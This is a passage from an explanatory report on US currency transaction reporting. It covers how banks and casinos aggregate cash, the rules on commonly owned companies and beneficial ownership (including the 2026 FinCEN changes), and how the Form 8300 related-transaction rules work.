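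Later courts have generally refused to infer guilty intent by combining pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge as proof in a civil case about false claims for government money. In the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, a judge let an indictment stand although prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. The judge later told the trial jury that it could find the company willful only if a particular employee had been willful. Nyquist and colleagues also report that Justice Department officials signaled in 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge spread among employees.

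These disputes mainly concern criminal liability. A bank's duty to aggregate depends on the 1987 definition. The two withdrawals of $5,500 would meet that definition if an existing system could match them. Treasury's mention of systems suggests that a bank does not automatically know every conclusion that follows from its employees' combined knowledge.

### What a casino's own records would show

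For casinos, the Code of Federal Regulations defines this knowledge. A casino is deemed to know of multiple transactions if an owner, partner, officer, director or employee knows of them in the course of the job, "including knowledge from examining the books, records, logs" and computer files that the casino keeps, either because the law requires it or in the ordinary course of business.

The clause's long list of records makes more sense if the casino is responsible for what an employee would have found by examining them. If the clause covered only what an employee had actually learned from the records, the list would add nothing, because that knowledge would count anyway.

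Suppose a gambler buys $6,000 of chips at one table and $5,000 at another on the same gaming day. Staff at each table write his name and the amount in a log, but nobody compares the two logs. On the broader reading, the casino knows about the $11,000 and must report it. A bank with the same entries in paper records at two branches probably would not have to report the total if it had no system for comparing them.

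### The promise of no new systems

In practice, examiners now expect more of banks than the 1987 explanation called for. The FFIEC manual states that management "must ensure that systems or practices appropriately aggregate currency transactions throughout the bank". It also suggests that a compliance officer or senior manager approve any staff override of an aggregation system, and that the bank review reports of those overrides.

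The words "or practices" allow a small bank to have employees compare the day's slips by hand, but a bank with forty branches could hardly satisfy an examiner that way. Banks must also maintain internal controls that ensure they comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, so an examiner who finds that a bank can't add up cash from its own branches can criticize its controls without proving that it knew of any particular set of transactions. In interviews for GAO's 2024 study, many representatives of financial institutions said that aggregation had increased their costs, including spending on staff and information technology.

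FinCEN fined Capital One $390 million, in part because it found that the bank had negligently failed to file CTRs on time for its check-cashing group. The bank had left armored-car shipments out of the internal system it used for CTRs, so about 50,000 cash transactions went unreported over three years, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Settles FinCEN Charges for BSA Violations*. The penalty also covered willful failures to maintain an anti-money-laundering program and to report suspicious transactions. Any shipment above $10,000 was reportable by itself, so the case doesn't directly test the 1987 promise, but it suggests that a bank can't expect much leniency when its system overlooks cash.

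The promise probably matters most where a bank's records could not have revealed the total, for example when the people who brought the cash had no accounts and gave no names. Even an expensive system can't match transactions by people whom nobody identified, so what a bank knows about conductors depends on what its tellers ask them.

### Whom do tellers identify?

The banks GAO interviewed differed on when tellers should collect information about the person conducting a cash transaction. Some collected it for every transaction, some started at a low amount such as $500, and some asked only when a transaction exceeded $10,000. One difficulty is that a teller who takes $6,000 in the morning can't know whether the same person will bring more in the afternoon.

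One large bank collected conductor information on transactions starting at $500 because it believed the aggregation rules required this, although the information often never went into a CTR. Another representative said identifying every conductor was a best practice that many banks follow. Three large banks interpreted the rules differently and chose not to collect conductor information on transactions below the reporting threshold.

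Suppose a courier with no account at the bank deposits $6,000 for a florist at one branch and $6,000 for a bakery at another. Neither business's deposit exceeds $10,000, but the courier has brought in $12,000. If the bank records who makes each cash deposit of $500 or more, it can match his name across the two branches, and if its system does so, it must file a CTR. If the bank asks for names only on deposits above $10,000, it doesn't learn his. Unless an employee recognizes him, it doesn't know the total and doesn't have to file.

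A bank that asks more questions files more reports, as does a bank with better computer systems. But it would be hard to accuse the bank that asks fewer questions of willful blindness, since it had no suspicion about the courier. The CTR form even has a box for cases in which the bank identified none of the conductors.

### Two boxes on the CTR

That box is "Aggregated transactions", which the bank checked for the restaurant with four unidentified deposits of $3,000. A bank may check it only if all of these conditions hold:

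- The bank identified none of the people who conducted the transactions.
- Each transaction was for $10,000 or less.
- At least one transaction took place with a teller.

The last condition rules out cases where all the cash came through the night depository, the mail, an ATM or an armored car, as Campbell explains in her guidance for banks. In those cases, the bank has no conductor to name because of how the cash arrived. The "Aggregated transactions" box is for reports that don't name a conductor even though someone dealt with a teller in person.

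"Multiple transactions" is a separate box with a wider use. Under FinCEN guidance quoted in BankersOnline's *Cash Exchange CTR*, a bank checks it when there were several cash-in or cash-out transactions, of any amount, by or for the person on the report in one business day. It doesn't matter whether the bank identified the conductors or whether a teller was involved. These examples show how the two boxes combine:

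| Deposits in one business day | "Multiple transactions" | "Aggregated transactions" |
|---|---|---|
| A customer whom the bank identifies deposits $6,000 and later $5,000 into her account | Yes | No |
| Unidentified people make four deposits of $3,000 for a restaurant, one of them with a teller | Yes | Yes |
| The same four deposits all arrive through the night depository | Yes | No |
| An employee whom the bank identifies deposits $12,000 for the restaurant, and an unidentified person deposits $2,000 | Yes | No |

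A bank that identifies every conductor will almost never check the "Aggregated transactions" box, because the box doesn't apply if even one conductor was identified. A bank that asks for names only above $10,000 will check it more often, whenever smaller deposits to one account add up to a reportable total and at least one of them went through a teller who didn't ask for a name.

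## Whose transactions are they?

The aggregation rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of any person". FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) divides this phrase into two tests. A bank must file a CTR if it knows that one person conducted transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a business day. This test covers the courier who brought in $6,000 for a florist and $6,000 for a bakery, even though neither shop's total exceeded $10,000. The bank must also file if it knows that transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a business day were on behalf of one person, no matter who carried the cash.

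### Conductor totals and beneficiary totals

For a person *p* and a business day *d*, let *By(p, d)* be the cash in from transactions that the bank knows *p* conducted, and let *For(p, d)* be the cash in from transactions that it knows were on behalf of *p*. The bank must file if

*By(p, d)* > $10,000 or *For(p, d)* > $10,000.

The same two tests apply to cash-out transactions. A person who deposits their own money is both conductor and beneficiary, so the deposit counts toward their conductor total and their beneficiary total.

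In FinCEN's example, a man deposits $5,000 in cash into his personal account. Later that business day, he deposits $6,000 into his employer's account. If the bank is aware that the same man made both deposits, it must file a CTR:

| Person | Cash in conducted by this person | Cash in on behalf of this person |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | $11,000 | $5,000 |
| The employer | None | $6,000 |

The bank must file the report only because the same man brought in both sums. If a colleague had brought in the employer's $6,000, no total would have exceeded $10,000.

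On the current form, the bank fills in a separate section for each role a person played. FinCEN's CTR FAQ illustrates this with a similar pair of deposits. The employee would get one section for the $5,000 he deposited for himself and another for the $6,000 he deposited for his employer. The employer would get a section as the beneficiary of the same $6,000. An investigator who added up the three sections would get $17,000, although only $11,000 was deposited.

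The regulations define "person" to include partnerships, trusts, estates, joint ventures and Indian tribes. But a company can't appear in person to make a transaction, so it can be listed on the form only as a beneficiary. Its beneficiary total includes cash brought in by several people, as with the restaurant that received four deposits of $3,000.

When someone deposits cash into a joint account, the bank can't tell which holder the deposit is for. FinCEN presumes that it is for all of them, since each could draw on the balance. If John Smith deposits $5,000 and Jane Smith deposits $7,000 into their joint account, each has a beneficiary total of $12,000. The presumption can also produce a report on one spouse alone. If Jane deposits $7,000 into the joint account and a friend deposits $4,000 into an account that only John holds, John's beneficiary total is $11,000, though he made neither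 deposit, and Jane's is $7,000.

The rule is less clear when a person conducts one transaction and benefits from another. Suppose an employee deposits $6,000 for his employer, and his sister deposits $5,000 into his personal account. Both deposits are "by or on behalf of" him, and they total $11,000. But he conducted only $6,000 and benefited from only $5,000, so the deposits meet neither test in the 2012 guidance. FinCEN's reading seems better, because he neither deposited the full $11,000 nor owned it.

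### Finding out whose money it is

The person conducting a cash transaction may be acting for someone else. FinCEN's *How does a financial institution fulfill the requirement that it furnish information* (1989) makes the bank responsible for ascertaining "the real party in interest" when it files a CTR. The bank can ask the conductor. It may rely on its own records instead only if its internal controls are strong enough to satisfy it that the records show the true beneficiary.

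The ruling gives examples of when a financial institution should ask whether a customer is acting for someone else. An artist who has had an account at a bank for 15 years deposits $15,000. The bank knows that a local gallery is exhibiting her work and that the sum is in line with her sales, so if it is satisfied that the money is for her, the teller need not ask. A man who recently opened an account brings in $18,000 and wants it wired abroad. The bank has verified his identity but knows nothing else about him, so it should ask. A currency dealer should also ask a stranger who wants $12,000 in traveler's checks.

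A partner in a law firm deposits $50,000 in cash from three clients into an account where the firm keeps its clients' money. The bank knows from the type of account that the cash belongs to other people, but not who they are. It should ask her, and it should name the firm and all three clients on the CTR.

All of these transactions were reportable before anyone asked a question. The ruling helps much less with transactions below the threshold. Suppose a client gives two law firms $6,000 each, and both firms deposit the cash at the same bank on the same day. The bank has received $12,000 on the client's behalf, but neither deposit is reportable by itself, so the tellers have no duty to ask whose money it is. Unless the bank already knows that both deposits are for the same client, it won't know to add them together.

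For most small deposits, the account holder's name is used in place of the beneficiary's. A computer can easily total deposits by account holder, but it can do little to identify money the account holder is keeping for someone else.

### One owner, several companies

When a company deposits cash, the company is the beneficiary. But if three companies have the same owner, the bank has to decide whether their deposits are made on behalf of three persons or one.

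A bank put this question to FinCEN in June 2001. Its customer, "Mr. Smith" in FinCEN's reply, was the primary owner of three businesses that sold and serviced ATMs. Each had its own tax number and its own account at the bank, and Smith had primary signing authority over all three accounts. Employees of each business withdrew cash throughout the day. If an account held too little to cover a withdrawal, the money came from any of the three accounts, regardless of which business it was for. Wages for all three businesses' employees came from one account.

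FinCEN answered in Ruling 2001-2 that common ownership by itself doesn't require a bank to add companies' cash together, but it may matter in combination with other signs that the companies don't operate separately. Smith's three companies didn't operate separately, so the bank had to treat their cash transactions as one person's. For example, if a different employee from each company withdrew $4,000 on the same day, the bank would have to report $12,000 in cash out.

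The result suits the facts, because three accounts that cover one another's shortfalls work as a single pool of money, and it is hard to say which company a particular withdrawal is for. But FinCEN limited the ruling to the facts in the bank's letter and some later telephone calls, and other institutions asked how to treat customers whose finances were less intertwined. FinCEN responded with the 2012 guidance.

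FinCEN starts from a presumption that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons. A bank should not automatically combine their transactions just because they have the same owner. It can find that the presumption doesn't hold if, for example:

- the same employees staff the businesses, which share an address
- one business's accounts repeatedly pay another's expenses
- the business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses

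FinCEN added the address and the word "repeatedly" in 2012. The word presumably keeps a bank from aggregating two companies' transactions because one company once paid the other's electricity bill. If an owner regularly uses a company's account for personal expenses, the bank can also aggregate the owner's personal transactions with the company's. FinCEN gives no formula for weighing these facts and says that no universal rules apply.

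The bank makes the decision from information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. It can easily see payments from one company to another's landlord, because it processes them, and it has the companies' addresses from their account applications. It is less likely to know who works where, unless the same people keep bringing in both companies' deposits.

### Companies A and B

In FinCEN's example, two companies, A and B, have the same owner and address and continually mix funds between their separate accounts. The bank has concluded from these facts that they do not operate independently. On a single business day, A's account receives $6,000 in cash from one of A's employees, and B's account receives $5,000 in cash from one of B's. The bank should file a CTR for $11,000 in cash in and list A and B in separate sections as the beneficiaries.

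Now suppose the owner runs the companies separately, with different premises and staff, and neither company pays the other's bills. The same deposits are then $6,000 on behalf of A and $5,000 on behalf of B, so the bank files no report. FinCEN says that once a bank determines that businesses are independent, it should not aggregate their transactions.

If one employee had made both deposits, the bank would not need to decide whether the companies were independent, because he would have conducted $11,000 in transactions either way. The guidance on common ownership therefore matters mainly when different people bring in the cash or when the bank doesn't know who did.

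After a bank determines that companies are not independent, it aggregates their transactions "going forward". FinCEN doesn't explain this phrase, but it follows from the knowledge standard. Suppose A and B deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on June 3, and the bank files nothing. On June 10, the bank reviews the companies and concludes that they operate as one. It doesn't have to go back and report the June 3 deposits, because it had not yet concluded that both were on behalf of the same person. From June 10 on, it has that knowledge. Its conclusion is about how the companies operate rather than about particular deposits, so it applies to later days too, presumably until the owner separates the businesses.

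This spares banks from re-examining months of old deposits whenever they learn something about a customer, but it also gives them considerable control over when the duty begins. Under the guidance, a bank "may determine" that aggregation is appropriate, and it is expected to aggregate only after that determination. A bank that seldom reviews its business customers will make fewer such determinations and file fewer CTRs. Treasury's rule on deliberate ignorance limits this somewhat. It treats a bank as knowing that two companies are really one if the bank suspects this and avoids checking for that reason, though a bank that never had the suspicion is at less risk.

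### The same shops under different legal forms

The presumption of independence applies to companies, but many small businesses are sole proprietorships. A sole proprietor owns all of the business's assets and is personally responsible for its debts. In a ruling that updated its instructions for the CTR form, FinCEN (2020) states that a sole proprietorship is not a separate legal person from its owner. Cash transactions for the business and for the owner's household are therefore on behalf of the same person, and the bank adds them together without first having to overcome the presumption.

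A trade name doesn't make a sole proprietorship a separate person from its owner. FinCEN's *Reporting of Certain Currency Transactions for Sole Proprietorships and Legal Entities* (2008) gives the example of Jane Q. Smith, who operates as ABC Express. The business has several employees, its own address and its own tax number, but it is still legally Jane. If she formed a single-member limited liability company, the company would be a separate person even if it used her tax number, because it would be responsible for its own liabilities.

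So a shared address can count against two companies, while separate addresses do nothing to divide a sole proprietor from her shop. The effect on reporting can be large. Suppose that one owner has two shops, and that on one business day an employee of one shop deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000:

| How the owner holds the two shops | Largest beneficiary total | CTR |
|---|---|---|
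| Two trade names of a sole proprietor | $11,000 | Yes |
| Two locations of one company | $11,000 | Yes |
| Two companies that operate independently | $6,000 | No |
| Two companies that the bank has found are not independent | $11,000 | Yes |

The difference in reporting grows with the number of locations. If one company owns ten car washes and ten managers deposit $9,000 each, the bank reports $90,000. If the owner has put each car wash into its own company, with its own staff and accounts, the bank does not have to report the same deposits. Incorporating a business is cheap, so this is a weakness in the aggregation rules. An owner who created the companies to avoid CTRs would be structuring, but the bank would have to infer that purpose from deposits that look like ordinary takings.

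The 2020 ruling mainly concerned how to fill in the form. A sole proprietor with several trade names needed a separate section for each name involved in the transactions. A company with several locations needed one section for its head office, showing the total, and another for each location. FinCEN wanted more complete data for law enforcement. Under the 2008 ruling, a single section with the owner's details and the trade name had been enough, although FinCEN also accepted two.

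Banks never had to make the change, because FinCEN suspended the 2020 ruling "until further notice" three days before it was due to take effect on April 6, 2020. It announced the suspension in a notice about the COVID-19 pandemic, *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Provides Further Information to Financial Institutions* (2020). FinCEN told banks to continue their prior practice, but those that had already changed their systems could keep using the new format. Burnett, who answers bankers' questions on the website BankersOnline, later wrote that FinCEN had not reactivated the ruling and might be waiting for a wider overhaul of its forms. The suspension doesn't affect whose cash a bank adds together, because the 2008 ruling also treats a sole proprietor and her business as one person.

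### What ownership records add

A bank has to know that two companies have the same owner before it can ask whether they are independent of each other. Banks had no general duty to find out who owned the companies they served until May 11, 2018, when the customer due diligence (CDD) rule that FinCEN issued in 2016 began to apply. The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and certain futures firms. It doesn't cover casinos or money transmitters, although they also have to aggregate cash.

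A beneficial owner is not the same as the beneficiary of a cash transaction. When a company deposits its takings, the company is the beneficiary, and its beneficial owners are the people behind it. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) sets out the two kinds that a bank must identify:

- each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity
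- one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a senior executive

At most four people can each own 25% of the equity without overlapping claims to the same shares, so a company will normally name between one and five people. The customer gives the bank each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, or another permitted number for people who are not US persons, and certifies that the information is accurate. The bank must then verify each person's identity. This check can show that Maria Lopez exists and was born on the date she gave, but not that she owns the company.

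A bank can't combine two companies' cash transactions just because its records accurately show that they have the same owner. FinCEN presumes that the companies are independent even when the bank knows this, so the bank must also look at how they operate.

Suppose four people each own a quarter of a restaurant, and the restaurant deposits $6,000. If ownership were enough to attribute a deposit to someone, the $6,000 would count toward each owner's total, along with the deposits of every other company in which that person held a quarter share. An investor with stakes in several unrelated restaurants would appear on CTRs almost daily for cash he had never seen and couldn't spend, and the reports would mostly describe investments.

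Ownership records are more useful for deciding which companies to examine. A bank that can search them by Social Security number can list the companies with a common owner, and staff can then check whether those companies pay one another's bills. When FinCEN issued the CDD rule, it said it expected banks to use ownership information for CTR aggregation, as they use other customer information. Under the 2012 guidance, a bank is to rely on what it learns in the ordinary course of business, which now includes the names of a company's owners.

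### The 2026 changes

Until 2026, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened an account, even if it had opened another one the day before. Banks had complained since the rule was new. In a 2020 comment that FinCEN quotes, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, called the repeated checks extremely burdensome and said they had no corresponding benefit.

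FinCEN granted relief on February 13, 2026. A bank can now limit these checks to three situations:

- when a company first opens an account with it
- when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question
- when its own risk-based procedures for monitoring customers require a check

In the last case, the bank may reuse the information it has if the customer confirms, even verbally, that it is still accurate. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. Banks may continue to check at every new account if they prefer.

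As a result, the ownership records that banks use for aggregation may go out of date more easily. Suppose the owner of Company A buys Company B, which already banks at the same branch, and B opens a second account a year later. Previously, the bank would have had to ask about B's owners at that point and would probably have learned that A and B now had the same one, but now it may never ask. FinCEN acknowledged that the repeated checks might generate useful information, but judged them increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

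The loss is probably modest. Since 2018, banks had been able to reuse old ownership information for a new account if the customer confirmed that it was still accurate and the bank had no reason to doubt it. The relief often removed a question that the customer would have answered with "no change", but the bank had to ask that question at a fixed time, whether or not it had noticed a reason to ask.

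In 2018, the CDD rule did not require banks to identify the owners of companies that already had accounts. Such a company would name its owners when it next opened an account. Read literally, the February order no longer requires this, because the new account is not the company's first and the bank has no earlier ownership information to doubt. FinCEN probably didn't intend to exempt these companies, because it assumed that the bank had already identified the owners once. The bank's risk procedures might still require it to identify them.

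On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write the relief into the regulations permanently. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm alert, describes two other main changes. The proposal would confirm that banks can ask for more information about owners, including immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors warrant it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal the day FinCEN issued it.

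The amount of work at stake is uncertain. Gayed (2026) reports in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* that FinCEN estimated companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers. FinCEN assumed that each institution opens 1.5 such accounts per business day, 250 days a year. This treats a small credit union the same as a national bank, and FinCEN conceded that it had limited information and that 1.5 might be too low. The estimate also includes companies' first accounts, for which banks would still have to check the owners.

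None of these changes alters the aggregation rule. WilmerHale notes that the proposal changes only the requirements on beneficial owners, not other duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. The proposal also leaves the 25% threshold in place.

### A national register that covers few companies

A bank that relies on its customer's word about ownership would benefit from an independent source. Congress provided for one in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021 and required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. American Coin-Op (2025), a trade magazine for laundry owners, told readers that most companies, including theirs, would have to name anyone who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control. The deadline was January 1, 2025.

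Court orders halted enforcement in December 2024. FinCEN reinstated the requirement in February 2025 with a new deadline of March 21, then said it would impose no fines or penalties until it issued a revised rule. That rule took effect on March 26, 2025, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by an association of state credit union supervisors. The rule exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

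The register therefore holds no required reports on the restaurants, car washes and laundries that deposit most of the cash in these examples. Sanneh (2026) observed in September, in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, that the administration was preparing new rules on what banks must learn about their customers' owners even though it had eliminated most ownership reporting to the government. The Act had also required FinCEN to propose a revised CDD rule by January 1, 2025, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted in March 2026 that FinCEN had not yet done so.

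For a company formed in the United States, a bank therefore again relies mostly on the customer's certification and the bank's own records.

### What a bank still can't find out

The most obvious omission is owners with less than 25%. Four people could each own 24% of a company, and a fifth the remaining 4%, and none of them would appear in the bank's records as an owner. The bank would learn only the name of the person in control, who might be a hired manager. An owner can also stay off the form by giving shares to relatives until he holds less than 25%. But if he keeps the benefit of those shares through a private understanding, they still count as his under the rule.

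This omission has a limited effect on the count, because ownership alone never justifies combining two companies' transactions. The bank can still see one company paying the other's rent, but if it doesn't know they share an owner, it may take the payment for ordinary business between two firms and not investigate.

Nominees, who appear as owners but hold shares for someone else, are harder to detect. The CDD rule covers ownership through any "contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise", so the company should name the person behind the nominee. If it names the nominee instead, the bank's identity check still succeeds, because the nominee is a real person with a real Social Security number. Suppose a drug dealer owns a laundry and pays his cousin to pose as the owner of a nail salon. The ownership records don't connect the two businesses, but the bank's payment records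 do if the laundry regularly pays the salon's wages.

Undisclosed principals, the people for whom a conductor is secretly acting, undermine aggregation the most because the bank can't calculate a beneficiary total for someone it doesn't know about. Suppose a man gives five acquaintances $9,000 each to deposit into their own accounts at one bank, and collects the money from them later. All $45,000 is deposited on his behalf, and the bank would have to file a report if it knew this, but the five customers appear to be depositing their own money. No deposit is large enough to require a teller to ask whose money it is, and the depositors would have good reason to lie if asked. The man doesn't need a company or an account, so no ownership rule applies to him.

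The conductor total still makes his scheme more expensive. If he deposited $9,000 in cash into each of the five accounts himself, he would have conducted $45,000 of transactions, and a bank that identified him each time would have to report them. He needs five people because each can bring that bank no more than $10,000 in a business day without a report. He has to pay each of them, and any of them might talk to the police. If conductor totals were dropped, as some have proposed, he could pay fewer helpers, at least until someone at the bank grew suspicious.

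## What does the twelve-month rule for other businesses count?

Car dealers, lawyers and other businesses that file Form 8300 add up only the cash they receive within twelve months for one transaction or for related transactions. A bank adds up the currency a person brings in for any purpose during a single business day, so the businesses' longer window doesn't mean that they count more cash.

### Two statutes, one form

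Two federal statutes require Form 8300. Section 6050I of the tax code, which took effect on January 1, 1985, requires businesses to file the report with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2001, Congress copied nearly all of that section into the Bank Secrecy Act as section 5331 of title 31, which requires businesses to report the same information to FinCEN (IRS, *Form 8300 History and Law*, 2026).

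FinCEN issued a matching regulation that December. Its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2001) explained that the statutes were similar enough for FinCEN to adopt the IRS's existing rules on multiple payments and accept one joint form for both. Businesses therefore had nothing new to file. The regulation is now section 1010.330 in title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

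Unlike the Bank Secrecy Act, the tax code requires a business to tell each person named on a required form that it has reported them. The business must send a statement showing the year's total reportable cash by January 31 of the following year. Enforcement also differs. IRS examiners usually check businesses under the tax code, and only FinCEN can impose the Bank Secrecy Act's penalties.

The threshold is also harder to change because it is set in two statutes. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act would raise the threshold in section 5331 to $30,000, according to *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. Unless Congress also changed the tax code, a dealer who took in $15,000 would still have to file the same form.

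### What counts as cash

For a CTR, only currency counts. For Form 8300, cash always includes the coins and banknotes of any country, and it sometimes includes cashier's checks, bank drafts, traveler's checks and money orders. These instruments count if each has a face value of $10,000 or less and the business receives them in a "designated reporting transaction". That is a retail sale of one of the following:

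- a consumer durable, meaning a physical item suited to personal use that should last at least a year and costs more than $10,000
- a collectible, such as a painting, a rug or gold coins
- travel or entertainment costing more than $10,000 for a single trip or event

They also count in any other transaction if the business knows that the customer is using them to avoid a report.

The first four examples below come from the regulation, and the last is from The Tax Adviser's *Reporting cash receipts over $10,000* (2022), an article for accountants:

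| Purchase | Payment | Cash counted | Form 8300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins, $13,200 | $6,200 in currency and a $7,000 cashier's check | $13,200 | Yes |
| Boat, $16,500 | One cashier's check for $16,500 | None | No |
| Jewelry, $12,000 | $2,400 in traveler's checks and a $9,600 personal check | $2,400 | No |
| Car, $11,500 | $2,000 in currency and a $9,500 cashier's check from a bank loan | $2,000 | No |
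| Tow truck, $17,000 | $9,500 in currency and a $7,500 cashier's check | $9,500 | No |

A tow truck isn't a consumer durable, so the tow truck buyer's cashier's check doesn't count and the sale doesn't have to be reported. The car buyer's check doesn't count because it came from a bank loan. Checks paid under some installment and down-payment plans don't count either.

The rule counts small cashier's checks but not large ones because a bank that sells a cashier's check for more than $10,000 in currency has to file a CTR. The *Anzalone* defendant bought checks below that amount. If he spent his three $8,500 checks on a $25,500 car today, the dealer would count all three.

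Wire transfers, personal checks and card payments never count as cash. Congress added digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, to the tax code's definition of cash in 2021, but the IRS announced in 2024 that businesses don't have to count them until it issues regulations.

### A year's cash from one customer

The twelve-month rule counts the cash a business receives from one buyer as a result of one transaction. Many readers think it counts all the cash a customer pays the business over a year, and the IRS's own summaries encourage this mistake. *About Publication 1544, Reporting Cash Payments of Over $10,000* tells businesses to report if they receive more than $10,000 from one buyer in twelve months "as a result of a transaction", and a hurried reader could easily miss that this means one transaction.

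The IRS's *Report of cash payments over $10,000 received in a trade or business* gives car dealers clearer answers. A dealer doesn't have to file a report when a customer buys five cars at different times in a year for a total of $15,000, if no car costs more than $10,000 and the dealer has no reason to believe that the purchases are connected.

A business adds payments together only if one of these is true:

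- They are payments on a single transaction.
- They are for transactions that took place within 24 hours of each other.
- They are for transactions further apart that the business knows, or has reason to know, are connected.

### One transaction paid in parts

The regulation defines a transaction as the "underlying event precipitating the payer's transfer of cash to the recipient", such as a sale, a rental, a loan or the repayment of a debt. Multiple cash payments for the same event are part of one transaction.

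In one of the regulation's examples, a lawyer agrees to defend a client in a criminal case and charges by the hour. The client pays $8,000 in cash the first month and $4,000 the next. The lawyer must report $12,000 because both payments are for the same legal services. In another example, a customer has a tacit agreement with a gold dealer to buy $36,000 of bullion. They can't avoid a report by recording it as four sales of $9,000.

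The IRS's *Cash payment report helps government combat money laundering* (2019) also treats a taxi driver's weekly lease payments to a taxi company as the same transaction. If he pays $400 a week in cash, his 25th payment brings the total to exactly $10,000, and the company must file a report after his 26th. A bank that received $400 a week from him would never have to file a CTR on those deposits alone.

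The rule is harder to apply to a service that the customer can cancel at any time. A gas and electric company asked the IRS whether it had to add up each customer's monthly cash payments. Most customers could leave without paying a fee, so each month's energy might have counted as a new purchase. In *Private Letter Ruling 1309008*, a 2012 letter reprinted on the website Ezel, the IRS answered that the continuing supply of energy was a single transaction, even though the company billed for it monthly. A shop owner who pays a $900 electricity bill in cash every month would therefore pass the threshold with the twelfth payment, which brings the total to $10,800.

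The ruling is binding only for that company, but it makes sense because an electricity customer doesn't make a new decision to buy each month, the way the customer with five cars decided to buy each one.

### Two purchases within 24 hours

Transactions between the same payer and recipient within 24 hours are always related, even if they have nothing else in common. The IRS emphasizes in its guide to the form that this means 24 hours, not a calendar day or a banking day. In an example from The Tax Adviser, a customer buys a table for $8,000 one afternoon and returns the next morning to buy a painting for $2,500. The store must report $10,500. A bank would usually assign deposits made at those times to different business days.

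Separate paperwork doesn't matter either. If a bidder at a one-day auction pays $9,240 for one lot and $1,732.50 for another, the auction house has to report $10,972.50 even though it bills each lot separately.

The 24-hour rule can also affect payments made months later. IRS lawyers considered a customer they called John, who bought an annuity and a life insurance policy from the same company on the same day in January 2009. In April, he paid another $1,000, which brought his total cash payments above $10,000. In earlier advice, *8300 example in interviews* (2011), the lawyers had concluded that the purchases were related by definition because he made them on the same day.

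The IRS's *Form 8300 questions* (2010) confirmed this and explained that whether the insurer knew or had reason to know of a connection "does not come into play" when the purchases are within 24 hours. Under the same guidance, once two transactions are related, the insurer adds up the payments on both for up to twelve months. The April payment therefore counted, although it arrived long after the 24 hours had ended.

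The 24-hour test therefore depends on when the customer made the purchases, while the twelve-month test depends on when the business received the money. If John had bought the life insurance a week later, and the insurer had no reason to connect it with the annuity, the insurer would have totaled the payments on each product separately.

The IRS isn't entirely consistent about this. In an example from its answers to dealers, a customer buys one car on January 31 and another on February 6, then pays $10,000 in cash for each on the same day. The IRS requires a report because the dealer received more than $10,000 in cash within 24 hours, although the sales were almost a week apart. A better reason might be that the customer connected the two debts by paying them together.

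Hall (2024), in *BSA Legalized Substance Industry*, uses that reason in advice to IRS examiners about cannabis businesses. In Hall's example, a cannabis dispensary owes a grower money on three invoices and makes payments that cover parts of more than one invoice. Hall treats the invoices as related because the dispensary paid toward several of them at once.

### Later purchases that are connected

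Transactions more than 24 hours apart are related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that each is "one of a series of connected transactions". The regulations don't define "connected".

*Form 8300 Reporting for Pawnbroker Transactions* (Trice, 2015) explains it most fully. The advice concerned a company that ran pawnshops in New York City. In its example, a customer borrows $7,000 against a piece of jewelry and owes $1,250 in interest and fees at the end of the term. He pays the $1,250 in cash but not the $7,000, so the shop replaces the old loan with a new $7,000 loan on the same jewelry. This can happen several times.

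If he pays $1,250 on each of three loans and repays the $7,000 at the end of the third, all within twelve months, he will have paid $10,750 in cash. The shop would have to file a report only if the loans were related, because he paid no more than $8,250 on any one of them.

The company argued that the loans were legally separate under state law. Trice replied that related transactions are separate by definition, since otherwise they would be one transaction. The loans were related because each one existed as a result of the customer not paying off the previous one. If the customer had instead borrowed $4,500, repaid it and borrowed another $4,500 on the same jewelry a week later, the loans would seem unrelated without further evidence.

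Trice's reading also helps with a case the regulation leaves open. Suppose a coin dealer sells the same person $9,000 of gold coins on each of three successive days. The sales total $27,000, but they are related only if the dealer knows or has reason to know that they are connected. Trice considers the matching amounts and goods and the successive dates suggestive but not sufficient by themselves. A dealer who heard the customer say on the first day that he wanted $27,000 of coins in all would clearly meet that standard.

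It's harder to find one test that explains all of the IRS's examples. If a client pays a travel agent $8,000 for a trip and two days later pays $3,000 to bring someone else along, the IRS considers the transactions related. But if a customer buys a car for $9,000 and later pays the dealer $1,500 for a new transmission and a paint job, they are not related unless the extra work was part of the original deal. The second purchase depends on the first in both examples, so dependence alone isn't enough to make transactions related. Perhaps the difference is that the travel agent's client is adding to a purchase that isn't finished yet, while the car's owner is spending money on something he already has.

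### How the count runs

The count begins with the first payment. If that payment is more than $10,000, the business reports it within 15 days. Otherwise, the business adds later payments until the total exceeds $10,000, and it reports the total within 15 days of the payment that pushed the total above $10,000. Then it starts a new count with the next payment.

Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a kitchen and pays in cash installments during 2026:

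| Date | Payment | Total not yet reported | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
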